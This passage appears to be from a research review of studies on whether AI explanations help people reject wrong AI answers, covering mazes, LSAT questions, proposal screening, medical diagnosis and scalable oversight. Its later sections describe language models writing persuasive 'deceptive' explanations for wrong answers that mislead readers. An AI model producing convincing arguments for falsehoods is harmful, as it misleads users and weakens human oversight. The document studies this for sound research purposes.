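Zhou and colleagues' interactive diagrams helped people find errors in a solution, while the highlights in *HoT* made people more inclined to believe the answer. Both made the reasoning easier to read, so explanations that help must differ in some other way from those that only persuade. Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. An explanation can be clear, or faithfully describe how the AI reached its answer, without making the answer easier to verify.

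### Explanations that a reader can check

Finding the way through a large maze may take minutes, but if an AI draws its route, a person can follow the line in seconds and see whether it crosses a wall. The drawn route works like a proof, because if every part of it is valid, the answer must be right.

A program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend can't give an explanation that lets a judge verify the prediction. If it gives his age and earlier convictions as its reasons, a judge can confirm these facts and still not know whether he will reoffend.

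Fok and Weld argue that the explanations in most earlier experiments did not make the AI's answers easier to verify, which would explain why people given explanations rarely did better than the AI alone. They also argue that most decisions people might want help with cannot be easily verified, whatever form the explanation takes.

They distinguish two ways of grading a person's reliance on AI. The first looks at the outcome, so following a wrong answer is always a mistake. The second looks at the strategy, and counts following a wrong answer as a mistake only if the person could have expected to do better by ignoring the advice. A lender who follows forecasts that are usually better than her own has a sensible strategy, even when a borrower defaults. So if nobody can check the answers, the false acceptance rate includes decisions that a sensible person would make again.

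### Whether checking is worth the effort

Even an explanation that people can check helps only if they do check it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) propose in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people decide whether to check by weighing the effort against what they stand to gain. They tested this in five studies with 731 participants, who had to find the exit of a maze with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong.

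In hard mazes, people who saw an explanation followed wrong advice less often than people who saw only the AI's answer. In easier mazes, the explanation made little difference, presumably because people could solve them without it. Explanations that took more work to follow, such as written directions rather than a drawn route, did less to reduce overreliance. Paying people more for correct answers also reduced overreliance.

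The payment result is the best evidence that people choose how hard to look, because a bonus changes nothing on the screen and can only work by making people try harder. A drawn line might help just because errors in it are easy to see, without people weighing whether checking is worth the effort.

A simple formula shows what an explanation can change. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a probability *w* that the answer is wrong. If it is wrong, a check has a probability *g* of exposing the error, and avoiding the mistake is worth *B* to her. If checking costs her *C* in time and effort, it pays when:

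w × g × B > C

For example, if she expects one answer in five to be wrong, a check would expose half the errors, and a correct verdict earns her 50 cents, then checking gains her 5 cents on average. That might justify a few seconds' work but not ten minutes. (The formula leaves out the risk that checking leads her to reject a right answer.)

A drawn route lowers *C* and raises *g*, so it encourages checking. A merely persuasive text changes neither, but it lowers *w*. If she now expects only one answer in twenty to be wrong, the gain from checking falls to 1.25 cents. A person who stops checking because an explanation is convincing therefore need not be careless, provided she has some reason to think convincing explanations accompany right answers.

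Whether evaluators look at an explanation can depend on what they are paid for. Infobae's *Los empleados no están cuestionando lo suficiente los consejos de la IA* (2026) describes an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School in which participants acted as loan officers and reviewed real applications for $10,000 loans, which an AI system had rated for risk. Participants often chose not to see the explanation for a rating, although it could have revealed whether race or gender had influenced the rating. They were more likely to skip it when their bonus depended on the loan being repaid.

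This result may look like the opposite of the maze result because the bonuses differed. The bonus in the maze studies rewarded people for finding the AI's errors, while the loan officers' bonus did not reward them for finding discrimination. Knowing about discrimination could have forced the loan officers to choose between their money and their principles.

### Making people think before they see the advice

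Designers can also force people to engage with a question. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of doing this with 199 people, who chose ingredient swaps to lower the carbohydrates in a meal. In one version, participants decided first, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their minds. In another, they had to ask for the suggestion, and in the third, they had to wait for it.

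Together, these designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and its explanation immediately. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The designs also gave less benefit to people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, and those people may have needed the most help.

*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) describes the same trade-off across this line of research and notes that some of the methods also take users more time. A company that chooses its interface by user satisfaction would therefore tend to reject the designs that best protect users from the AI's mistakes.

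However, deciding first does not make an explanation useful. In Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, 27 students first solved visual puzzles alone. They then saw an AI's answer, followed by either a written explanation or a heatmap of the parts of the image that most affected the AI's output. They could change their answer after each step.

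Students' accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence barely changed when they saw the answer, but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 after the explanation. When the AI was wrong and a student had first disagreed with it, accuracy was 33.7% both before and after the explanation. The explanation therefore made students more confident in their decisions without helping them correct mistakes, although a study this small could have missed a modest benefit.

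### A test where explanations did help

The same researchers found a very different result with questions from the LSAT, the law school admission test. They randomly divided 80 science and engineering students into four groups of 20 and gave each student ten hard questions with answers from ChatGPT-5. They chose the questions so that six answers were right and four were wrong, but all the errors were the model's own.

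| What came with the AI's answer | Agreed with right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| **Model's explanation** | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| **Expert's explanation** | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| **Model's probabilities** | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Students who read the model's explanations accepted more right answers and corrected more wrong ones. They were the only group to beat the model's accuracy of 60%. If the explanations had only made students more willing to accept answers, they would have corrected fewer wrong ones.

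"Corrected" means a student rejected the AI's answer and chose the right one. Each question had four options, so a student could also reject a wrong answer and choose another wrong one. The false acceptance rate was therefore lower than it first appears from the table. An explanation could also raise the number of corrections by pointing students to the right option without making them more suspicious of the wrong one.

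The explanations may have succeeded on the LSAT because they covered the alternatives. The researchers had asked ChatGPT-5 to describe how each of the four options related to the question and to say how confident it was in each. If students saw all of this, they had material on the right answer even when the model had chosen a different one. In Hirt and Markman's firefighter experiment, considering a second possibility was enough to remove the bias that explaining one had caused. Explanations that argued only for the model's choice might not have had the same success.

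The statistical evidence is also weaker than the paper implies. Cohen and colleagues report identical test results for corrections and overall accuracy, so at least one is probably a mistake. The percentages correspond to 38 corrections out of 80 with the model's explanation and 22 out of 80 with no explanation. A simple comparison of these counts gives p ≈ 0.009, but it ignores that each student contributed four cases. There were 29 corrections with the expert's explanation, and the difference between that and the model's 38 could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.15).

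All the corrections also came from just four questions. If the model's text revealed the right option on one of them and every student noticed, that question alone could have raised the correction rate by 18 points, which is almost the whole difference.

### The same kind of text with visual puzzles

In another study, Cohen and colleagues gave visual puzzles to 100 students in five groups. Each puzzle shows a grid of shapes with one panel missing, and the student infers the pattern and picks the missing panel from eight options. Students were right 24.6% of the time unaided and between 53.5% and 60.5% with the AI's answer. No kind of extra information reliably improved accuracy over the answer alone.

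Students who read a written explanation agreed with 84.2% of the right answers but corrected only 16.2% of the wrong ones, the lowest rate of any group that had help from an AI. Students who saw an AI's probabilities for all eight options corrected 37.5%. The differences in corrections across groups fell just short of significance (p = 0.055). They are also hard to interpret because the explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the probabilities from a specialized image model, and the researchers chose the puzzles separately for each group to get six right and four wrong AI answers.

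Students rated their understanding at 4.1 out of 5 after reading explanations of the puzzles, only slightly below the 4.4 for explanations of the LSAT questions, so their ratings showed little sign of the problem.

### Arguments about things a reader cannot know

The LSAT questions and the puzzles contain everything needed to solve them, but the student and income profiles used by Marusich and colleagues did not. Explanations in that experiment increased reliance on the AI without improving accuracy.

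The explanations appeared word by word and the answer buttons appeared only at the end, so participants had time to read the text. People who read the extremely persuasive texts then took much longer to decide, but the extra time did not make them more accurate. Among people who saw the prediction alone or a neutral explanation, 31% were more accurate than the AI, compared with 23% of those who read one of the two persuasive versions, though this difference could be due to chance.

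Remedies that only make people think longer cannot give them information that is missing from both the case and the explanation.

### Screening innovation proposals

Evaluators often face questions that are even less clear-cut. In *The Narrative AI Advantage*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) studied one such case with MIT Solve, which funds ventures with a social purpose. They had 228 people screen 48 real proposals from its 2024 health equity competition, using a checklist to decide which should advance. GPT-4 recommended passing or failing each proposal. Each screener worked under two of three conditions: no AI, the recommendation alone, and the recommendation with a written rationale (the "narrative").

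In *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, Wright (2026) quotes the newest version of the research, which found that recommendations alone improved the screeners' decisions but recommendations with narratives did not. The narratives made screeners especially likely to follow GPT-4 when it recommended rejection, including when it was wrong. The researchers counted a rejection as wrong if an independent panel of experts thought the proposal should have advanced. A screener who follows GPT-4 in such a case accepts a wrong AI answer by rejecting the proposal.

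According to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary on a technology company's blog, screeners' decisions matched GPT-4's recommendations about 75% of the time with either kind of AI help and 54% of the time without it. If both kinds of help led to such similar rates of agreement, the narratives may mainly have changed *which* recommendations people followed. Okoone also reports that screeners let through fewer weak proposals when they saw narratives. The narratives thus seem to have reduced wrong acceptances but increased wrong rejections, a trade-off that may suit fraud detection but not a programme looking for unusual ideas. Neither article gives the size of the increase in wrong rejections.

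Both articles call the 228 screeners experienced, but the 2025 paper describes them as 72 experts and 156 community screeners. The experts were MIT Solve employees, financial sponsors or reviewers. The benchmark was also the opinion of a panel, which had four members according to Okoone, and nobody yet knows which proposals would have succeeded.

The 2025 paper separates objective criteria, which concern measurable facts, from subjective ones, which depend on personal judgment. When GPT-4 recommended failing a proposal on subjective criteria, screeners followed it 12 percentage points more often with a narrative than without one. On objective criteria, the narrative made no significant difference.

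One possible reason is that screeners could learn from the narrative which fact to look up. In mouse-tracking data, when GPT-4 recommended failing a proposal on objective criteria, screeners who clicked more were more likely to overrule it, especially if they had a narrative. But screeners who already disagreed with GPT-4 may have clicked more to find support for their view, and an overruled recommendation was not necessarily wrong.

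*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), a conference version of the research, analyzes 3,002 decisions, far more than most experiments on explanations, but they concern only 48 proposals. GPT-4 can have wrongly rejected only some of these, so a few unusually persuasive narratives could account for much of the effect.

### How well verifiability fits

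The table sorts these results by what a reader could check. The last column compares an explanation with the AI's answer alone.

| Task | What a reader could check | Effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Hard mazes** (Vasconcelos and colleagues) | The whole route | Less reliance on wrong answers |
| **LSAT questions** (Cohen and colleagues) | The argument, against the question | More corrections of wrong answers |
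| **Visual puzzles** (Cohen and colleagues) | The stated pattern, against the shapes | No reliable change |
| **Exam results and incomes** (Marusich and colleagues) | The facts, but not the outcome | More reliance, no gain in accuracy |
| **Proposals, objective criteria** (Lane and colleagues) | Facts in the application | No significant change in reliance |
| **Proposals, subjective criteria** (Lane and colleagues) | Very little | More reliance |

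Explanations clearly helped people reject wrong answers in only two cases, both on tasks where readers could check the answer. When readers could not check it, explanations mostly increased their reliance on the AI. The fact-checking study in which readers had the evidence open beside the claim also fits this pattern, since explanations did not measurably increase the use of wrong verdicts.

Fok and Weld claim that an explanation helps people reject wrong answers only if it makes the answers easier to check. The closest to a counterexample so far is Schemmer and colleagues' experiment with hotel reviews. Highlighted words cannot prove that a review is fake. People who saw them still seemed slightly better at telling right advice from wrong, but the improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

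Cases where checking was possible and the explanation still failed are much easier to find. A student who reads that each row of a puzzle gains one triangle can count the triangles, but written explanations did not help with the puzzles. Cohen and colleagues suggest that turning words back into shapes takes extra mental work. LSAT questions don't require that step, but in Bansal and colleagues' study, explanations made people less accurate on the LSAT questions the AI got wrong. Cohen and colleagues reused the expert-written explanations from that study, which readers could check against the question just as they could the model's explanations, and found no clear improvement.

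Lane and colleagues found that narratives had similar effects on expert and non-expert innovation screeners. This is harder to explain, because people who know a field should find a weak argument easier to check and so be swayed less. The reason may be how the study defined an expert, since a financial sponsor of MIT Solve does not necessarily know much about health care.

A lack of motivation can explain some of these failures. In Kim and colleagues' study, people accepted most wrong answers even when the explanation contradicted itself within a paragraph, which would have taken almost no effort to check. They may not have expected to find an error. But the theory predicts very little if a researcher can explain every success by saying that checking was easy, and every failure by saying that it was hard or that people saw no reason to try.

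A fair test would measure how burdensome people find checking before looking at their verdicts. Researchers could do this with a method that Vasconcelos and colleagues adapted from psychology for their fifth study. It puts a price on mental effort by having people choose between a harder task for more money and an easier one for less. Researchers could use it to find out how much people would pay to avoid checking an LSAT argument, a puzzle or a funding proposal, then predict where explanations will reduce false acceptance and where they will increase it.

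## Are clinicians misled by wrong diagnoses that come with explanations?

Unlike some of the experts who screened proposals for MIT Solve, physicians judging an AI system's diagnosis are trained in the kind of question they are judging, so they should be better at noticing reasons that don't fit the patient. In experiments, they still follow wrong diagnoses fairly often. The effect of the explanations is harder to establish, because in many studies physicians never see a wrong diagnosis without an explanation.

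### A model that looked at the wrong things

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues did make that comparison in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). They surveyed hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read vignettes (short case descriptions) of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each vignette included symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, the clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

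Each clinician first judged two cases alone, with a baseline accuracy of 73.0%. They then judged six cases with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. According to The Hospitalist, 231 clinicians saw only the predictions, while 226 also saw explanations, which were images highlighting the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. The table shows the change in accuracy from the baseline, in percentage points.

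| | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard model** | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| **Biased model** | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased predictions alone lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points. Adding explanations reduced that loss by about 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so the explanations may not have helped. Even at the top of that interval, clinicians would have been about four points less accurate than with no AI.

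According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations showed that the biased model relied on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who saw bone highlighted in a case of suspected pneumonia had grounds to distrust the prediction, but she had to work out what the highlighting meant and how far to discount the prediction. Jabbour concluded that developers need to explain a model's decisions in a way clinicians can understand.

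There is also little sign that the explanations made the harm worse. A highlighted X-ray contains no argument, so it may not persuade clinicians the way a written explanation can.

Other experiments disagree about whether image explanations help. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding highlighting raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), explanations helped dermatologists more than predictions alone, by 2.8 percentage points in the published version. None of these figures separates cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong.

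### Who lost 21 points

Written explanations might be more persuasive than highlighted images. In August 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a study of AI advice on skin diseases. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that when the AI was wrong, laypeople's accuracy fell by 21.1% with a text explanation and by 14.6% with the answer alone. In the same study, physicians' accuracy hardly changed when the AI was wrong.

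In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, the preprint of that study, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed 623 people without medical training 12 pictures each and asked them whether each picture showed melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. An image classifier made a prediction for every picture, and the researchers chose the pictures so that it was right on ten and wrong on two.

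Some participants saw only the prediction and the classifier's confidence in it. Others also saw a heat map, a set of similar images, or a short text by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images. The researchers gave GPT-4V the classifier's prediction, right or wrong, and asked it to explain the reasons for that prediction to a layperson. The table shows how many percentage points people's accuracy changed by after they saw the AI's advice.

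| What participants saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Prediction alone** | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| **With heat map** | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| **With similar images** | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| **With text** | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The wrong prediction accounts for 14.6 of the 21.1 points, and the text accounts for the other 6.5. The four formats rank in the same order in both columns, so formats that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong.

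There were only two possible answers, so anyone who answered wrongly when the AI was wrong had agreed with it. The text therefore raised agreement by 4.8 points when the AI was right and by 6.5 when it was wrong. Neither increase is clearly more than chance on its own (p = 0.18 and p = 0.11 after adjusting for participants' characteristics), but Xu and colleagues found a significant result when they tested the two together (p ≈ 0.03). That test shows that the text made people follow the AI more, but it doesn't show that the text made them worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones. By the break-even formula, the text would improve overall accuracy with any classifier that is right more than about 58% of the time, and this one was right 83% of the time.

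In one of the misleading explanations, the classifier had called an unusual but harmless mole melanoma, and GPT-4V supported this with the standard melanoma checklist, writing that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". According to Xu and colleagues, the explanations more often cited features that were only partly present or hard to see, and seldom invented one. A layperson who looks for asymmetry in a slightly uneven mole will probably find some, so checking the picture against the explanation can make the wrong diagnosis seem more plausible.

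Laypeople were also swayed by poor text explanations. Three dermatologists rated how correct and informative each explanation was. When the AI's prediction was right but the explanation was rated low, text improved laypeople's accuracy by about 11 points more than heat maps did. Trusting the text helped them in those cases, but it suggests that they were not judging the explanations closely.

The evidence on confidence is less clear than the news reports imply. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT News article by Zewe, says that people were more confident about their wrong answers when they had help from a language model. The preprint reports that when the AI was wrong, laypeople's confidence matched their accuracy less well with text than with the other formats (p < 0.001). But across all pictures, average confidence rose by 1.9 points both with the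 text and with the prediction alone. Since the AI was right about most pictures, this average could hide a rise in confidence on the pictures it got wrong.

### Why the physicians' accuracy hardly moved

Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians a much harder task. The physicians saw 12 pictures of skin diseases and typed in up to three possible diagnoses for each, without a list of options. Without help, their first diagnosis was right in 11.5% of cases. AI advice raised their accuracy by 21.5 percentage points on average, but wrong advice barely changed it.

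The data can't support the researchers' conclusion that physicians resisted the AI's errors, or the description of expertise as a firewall in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department. Suppose a physician first guesses psoriasis for a patient with eczema, then changes her answer to Lyme disease after the AI suggests it. She has followed wrong advice, but her accuracy is the same because both answers are wrong. Accuracy can fall only when a physician starts with the right diagnosis, and these physicians seldom did. Jabbour's clinicians started at 73% accuracy, so theirs could fall much further.

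The next table compares the text with the prediction alone in both groups. It shows the adjusted difference in how much accuracy changed, in percentage points.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Laypeople** | +5.1 (p = 0.18) | −6.2 (p = 0.11) |
| **Primary care physicians** | −10.0 (p = 0.11) | +2.8 (p = 0.65) |

The physicians tended to follow the AI less when it came with a text, but chance could explain either figure. Zewe reports that clinicians did best with the prediction alone, but that difference was not significant either. Their accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the prediction alone and by 17.7 with the text.

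Because the laypeople and physicians did different tasks, Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. They called participants "deferential" if they were right only when the AI was right. After adjustment, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians (p = 0.037). This is better evidence that experience helps, but the measure mixes deference with skill, because a student who would have missed the difficult cases without any AI also counts as deferential.

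The same problem affects the finding that deferential laypeople were less accurate before they saw the AI's advice (65.8% against 72.5%). People who are bad at the task will more often be wrong on the two pictures the AI got wrong, whether or not they follow its advice.

Experience may also protect physicians less when they see the AI's suggestion before answering. Xu and colleagues used this order for some participants. Among physicians who received text explanations, the share who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher with this order. But the researchers divided the 153 physicians among eight groups, so this difference is only about four people. The order also had no measurable effect on the accuracy of physicians' final answers.

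### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Tests of specialists who usually know the answer show more clearly how often wrong advice persuades people. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 physicians working in dermatology, 20 of whom had at least ten years' experience after residency. Each physician answered 16 exam questions alone, then saw the answer from CORA, a system that searches medical texts before a language model answers. CORA's wrong answers were mistakes the model actually made.

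CORA showed physicians the passages it had cited for its answer, with the relevant sentences highlighted, but gave no argument for the answer. The physicians judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer before deciding whether to change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

In 48 cases, a physician had the right answer and CORA had a wrong one. Physicians gave up the right answer in 17 of these (35%), so they could clearly be misled. But they also adopted CORA's answer in 64% of the cases where it was right and they were wrong. The table divides both kinds of case by what the physician thought of the citations.

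| Physician's judgment | Adopted CORA's right answer | Gave up own right answer when CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **At least one passage supports CORA** | 93 of 121 (77%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| **No passage supports CORA** | 17 of 50 (34%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

Chanda and colleagues write that physicians' resistance to wrong answers "fell" from 92% to 34.8% when the answers appeared to have support, but the two figures describe different decisions rather than a change in the same ones. The researchers did not vary the quality of the citations or show any group CORA's answers without them. A physician who already found CORA's answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously, much as people in Park and colleagues' study reported fewer errors in reasoning when they agreed with the verdict. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that the result is observational and rests on few cases.

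In the cases shown in the table, physicians found support in the citations for 71% of CORA's right answers and 48% of its wrong ones, a difference that chance would rarely produce. But once they had found support, they changed their answers 77% of the time when CORA was right and 65% of the time when it was wrong, a gap that chance could easily produce. They told good advice from bad mostly by judging the sources, so they often accepted a wrong answer when its source seemed plausible.

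A busy reader can easily assume that a source about the right disease and the right drug also contains the fact that settles the question, even when it doesn't. Chanda and colleagues cite earlier research in which citations raised people's trust in a language model's answers even when the researchers had picked the citations at random. That research measured trust among non-experts, not what physicians do.

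These physicians also had to judge every passage, whereas most of Kim and colleagues' participants never opened a source. Physicians who are free to skip the citations might catch fewer errors.

### Training, experience and step-by-step reasons

Teaching physicians about AI does not seem to be enough to protect them from its wrong advice. Chanda and colleagues cite a study in which flawed suggestions from a language model lowered accuracy even though the participants had received AI-literacy training. The suggestions were shown without supporting evidence, so the study does not measure what an explanation adds to wrong advice.

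The best evidence that written explanations can help physicians comes from radiology. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared several formats for a language model's diagnostic advice. Physicians who saw step-by-step reasoning were 7.2% more accurate than those who saw the model's standard output without an explanation (p = 0.04), and 9.7% more accurate than those who saw a differential diagnosis, a list of possible conditions (p = 0.004).

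Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the model's reasoning helps physicians find and correct its errors. That is plausible, because a radiologist can check each step against the case. But the 7.2% gain was in overall accuracy, so it does not show that physicians rejected more wrong diagnoses. The result for the list suggests that naming other diagnoses may help less than explaining them. The students in the firefighter experiment had to explain their alternatives.

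In some studies, experience has made less difference than we would expect if it protected clinicians from wrong explanations. Spitzer and colleagues found similar results for general and specialized radiologists. In the melanoma study where explanations raised accuracy, dermatologists' gains were almost uncorrelated with their experience (r = −0.08, 61 dermatologists). But both results concern how much physicians gain from explanations, and experience might still help them resist a wrong one.

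### What a vignette leaves out

All these experiments took place away from real patients. Xu's physicians had to diagnose a skin disease from one picture, without the patient's age, history or a physical examination. Chanda's physicians could not consult a colleague or a textbook. In a clinic, such information could expose a wrong diagnosis, so the experiments may overstate how often errors go uncorrected. A physician can also order a test or see the patient again, so a wrong first diagnosis need not lead to the wrong treatment.

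Other differences could make the risk higher in clinical practice. In Jabbour's study, half of the AI predictions came from the biased model, and each clinician saw only six predictions. Someone who uses a reliable system for months has many more chances to learn where it fails, but also more reason to stop checking it. A physician on a ward may also have less time than a study participant to read an explanation or open a source, because several patients are waiting.

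Laypeople's mistakes have different consequences from clinicians'. Columbia DBMI describes patients who arrive convinced of a chatbot's wrong diagnosis, so the doctor has to talk them out of it as well as find the right one. Someone who reads a convincing explanation that their melanoma is a harmless mole may not see a doctor at all.

Simulations can come much closer than vignettes to how physicians work. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* tested physicians in a mock intensive care unit with six simulated sepsis patients. The physicians reviewed each patient's data and examined a mannequin, and then an experimenter playing the nurse asked them what to prescribe for the next hour. But with only six patients per physician, such a study needs many physicians to collect enough decisions about unsafe advice, and even more to compare that advice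 with and without an explanation.

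## Do assigned wrong arguments mislead people as much as a model's own mistakes?

Jabbour and colleagues used a deliberately biased model to produce wrong diagnoses, whereas Chanda and colleagues relied on CORA's own mistakes. Similarly, researchers who study written explanations can either assign a model a wrong answer to defend or collect its natural errors.

### What each method offers

Assigning answers lets researchers produce as many wrong ones as they need. They can also show some people the right answer to a question and others the wrong one, as Kim and colleagues did, so that right and wrong answers are equally hard to judge. An adviser that defends whatever answer it is given also represents a system whose answers are unrelated to the truth. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) describes this as simulating a worst case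 for training on human feedback, in which people can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

But a model may argue poorly for an answer it would not otherwise give, as GPT-3.5 did when Si and colleagues had it defend the false claim about the *Citizen Kane* sled. Kenton and colleagues suspect that training models to be honest may make them worse at defending wrong answers.

Assigned errors usually make up half of the answers, so a person who accepts everything is right only half the time. Someone who accepts everything from a chatbot that is right 90% of the time does much better. By the formula for when checking is worthwhile, a check is five times as useful when half the answers are wrong as when a tenth are. Participants who realise how often the adviser is wrong may therefore check more carefully than they would in everyday use.

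A model's own mistakes are more realistic than assigned wrong arguments, but they are scarce. If a model is right 90% of the time, researchers need 5,700 verdicts to get 570 on wrong answers. The mistakes also tend to fall on questions that people find hard, as seems to have happened in Si and colleagues' fact-checking experiment. If people accept many of these mistakes, the reason may be the difficulty of the questions more than the explanations.

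Researchers can choose the source of errors independently of their frequency. Palod and colleagues, for example, used a model's own mistakes but set their share of the answers at half.

### Explanations written to support a false headline

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, used assigned errors to test what an explanation adds to the effect of a wrong label. They gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, true and false news headlines and had it complete the sentences "This is TRUE because" and "This is FALSE because". They call the completions supporting the wrong side "deceptive", although they, not GPT-3, chose the side.

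One false headline said that Planned Parenthood, an American provider of reproductive health care, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". GPT-3 supported it by writing that the organization was about to launch a bus tour for a campaign called "Abortion Without Apology".

The 589 participants each rated 20 headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), then saw feedback from the AI and could change their rating. About half of the feedback was wrong. One group saw only the label "true" or "false", and the other also saw an explanation.

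Wrong labels alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and explanations raised it by another 0.32 (p = 0.009). For true headlines, wrong labels lowered belief by 1.72 points, and explanations lowered it by another 0.72 (p = 0.0001). In both cases, the label accounted for about 70% of the combined effect, much as the wrong prediction did in Xu and colleagues' melanoma study.

Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. They had not planned this comparison, and the difference may have a simpler cause than greater persuasiveness. Someone who rates a true headline at 4 can move up by only one point after an honest explanation but down by three after a deceptive one. If people's first ratings were mostly on the correct side of the scale, deceptive explanations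 had more room to change them. The comparison between labels and explanations avoids this problem because both groups had the same room to move.

The explanations were also better than GPT-3's usual output. The researchers generated five for each side of a headline, kept the most relevant and least repetitive, and checked them by hand. This selection can make assigned errors more persuasive than a model's ordinary mistakes, but a model's tendency to hedge when told to argue for a falsehood makes them less persuasive.

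An earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), gives totals of 1,192 participants and 23,840 ratings because it includes people who judged trivia, but the results it describes are about headlines. One of its sample trivia items seems to have the wrong answer. The paper labels "The black box in a plane is black" as true and the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive. Flight recorders are bright orange, so anyone who believed that explanation was right.

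### Bad logic and personal traits

Danry and colleagues called an explanation logically valid if its truth would guarantee that the label was right. The bus tour explanation seems to fail this test, because Planned Parenthood could run such a tour without announcing an "Abort-a-Palooza". People rated false headlines 0.35 points lower when the deceptive explanation supporting them was invalid than when it was valid (p = 0.02). Invalid explanations had no such protective effect when they were used against true headlines.

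This suggests that some readers notice when the reasons don't support the conclusion. But only about half of the 28 headlines were false, so the result depends on roughly seven valid and seven invalid texts. The two sets may also have differed in other ways, such as how believable the headlines were.

The researchers also looked for traits that might protect people from being misled. Participants took a short version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each have a tempting wrong answer. Their scores did not clearly change how much wrong feedback affected them, with or without explanations. People who trusted the AI more were more influenced by wrong labels, but trust did not clearly change how much the explanations added to that influence.

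People who said they knew more about a headline's topic believed false headlines slightly more when they saw deceptive explanations (p = 0.02). Danry and colleagues suggest overconfidence as the reason. But participants rated their knowledge after reading the explanation, so a convincing one may have made them both feel knowledgeable and believe the headline.

### When the adviser picks its own side

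*Open consultancy* is consultancy in which the adviser chooses which answer to defend. Fabien Roger, who introduced the term in 2024, also intended the adviser to be trained on how convincing judges found it, but later researchers have used the term without the training.

Open consultancy is closer to how people normally use a model. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in something like a consultancy. Nobody has told the model to argue for a wrong answer, so any mistakes are its own.

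*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments of this kind. The researchers worried that people who evaluate a capable model expect it to be right and judge the evidence accordingly. An experiment with assigned errors tests this poorly, because deferring to the adviser gives bad results by design.

They also chose subjects that few participants would know: contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. In an earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people working with a model had done better than either people or the model alone. When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found signs that participants had answered the factual questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. That strategy improves accuracy even if nobody spots a bad argument, and it helps less as models get more factual questions right.

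### Study 1: questioning the model

Each of 192 participants answered four two-option questions. They gave a probability for each option, questioned GPT-3.5 freely, then gave their probabilities again. The researchers had asked the model the same questions directly beforehand, and it had answered exactly three of each person's four correctly. Participants knew only that the model was usually but not always right.

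Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%. They would have scored 75% if they had adopted the model's original answers. The gap between 71% and 75% is small but statistically significant (p = 0.007).

People's confidence in the model's original answer rose more when that answer was right than when it was wrong. The average increase in log-odds was 1.51 for right answers and 0.80 for wrong ones (p = 0.02). Someone who began at 50% would end up 82% confident in a right answer and 69% confident in a wrong one.

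Every participant had one question that the model had originally got wrong, and 72 of the 192 (37.5%) ended up with the right answer to it. Together with the overall accuracy, this implies that participants were right about 82% of the time on questions the model had originally got right.

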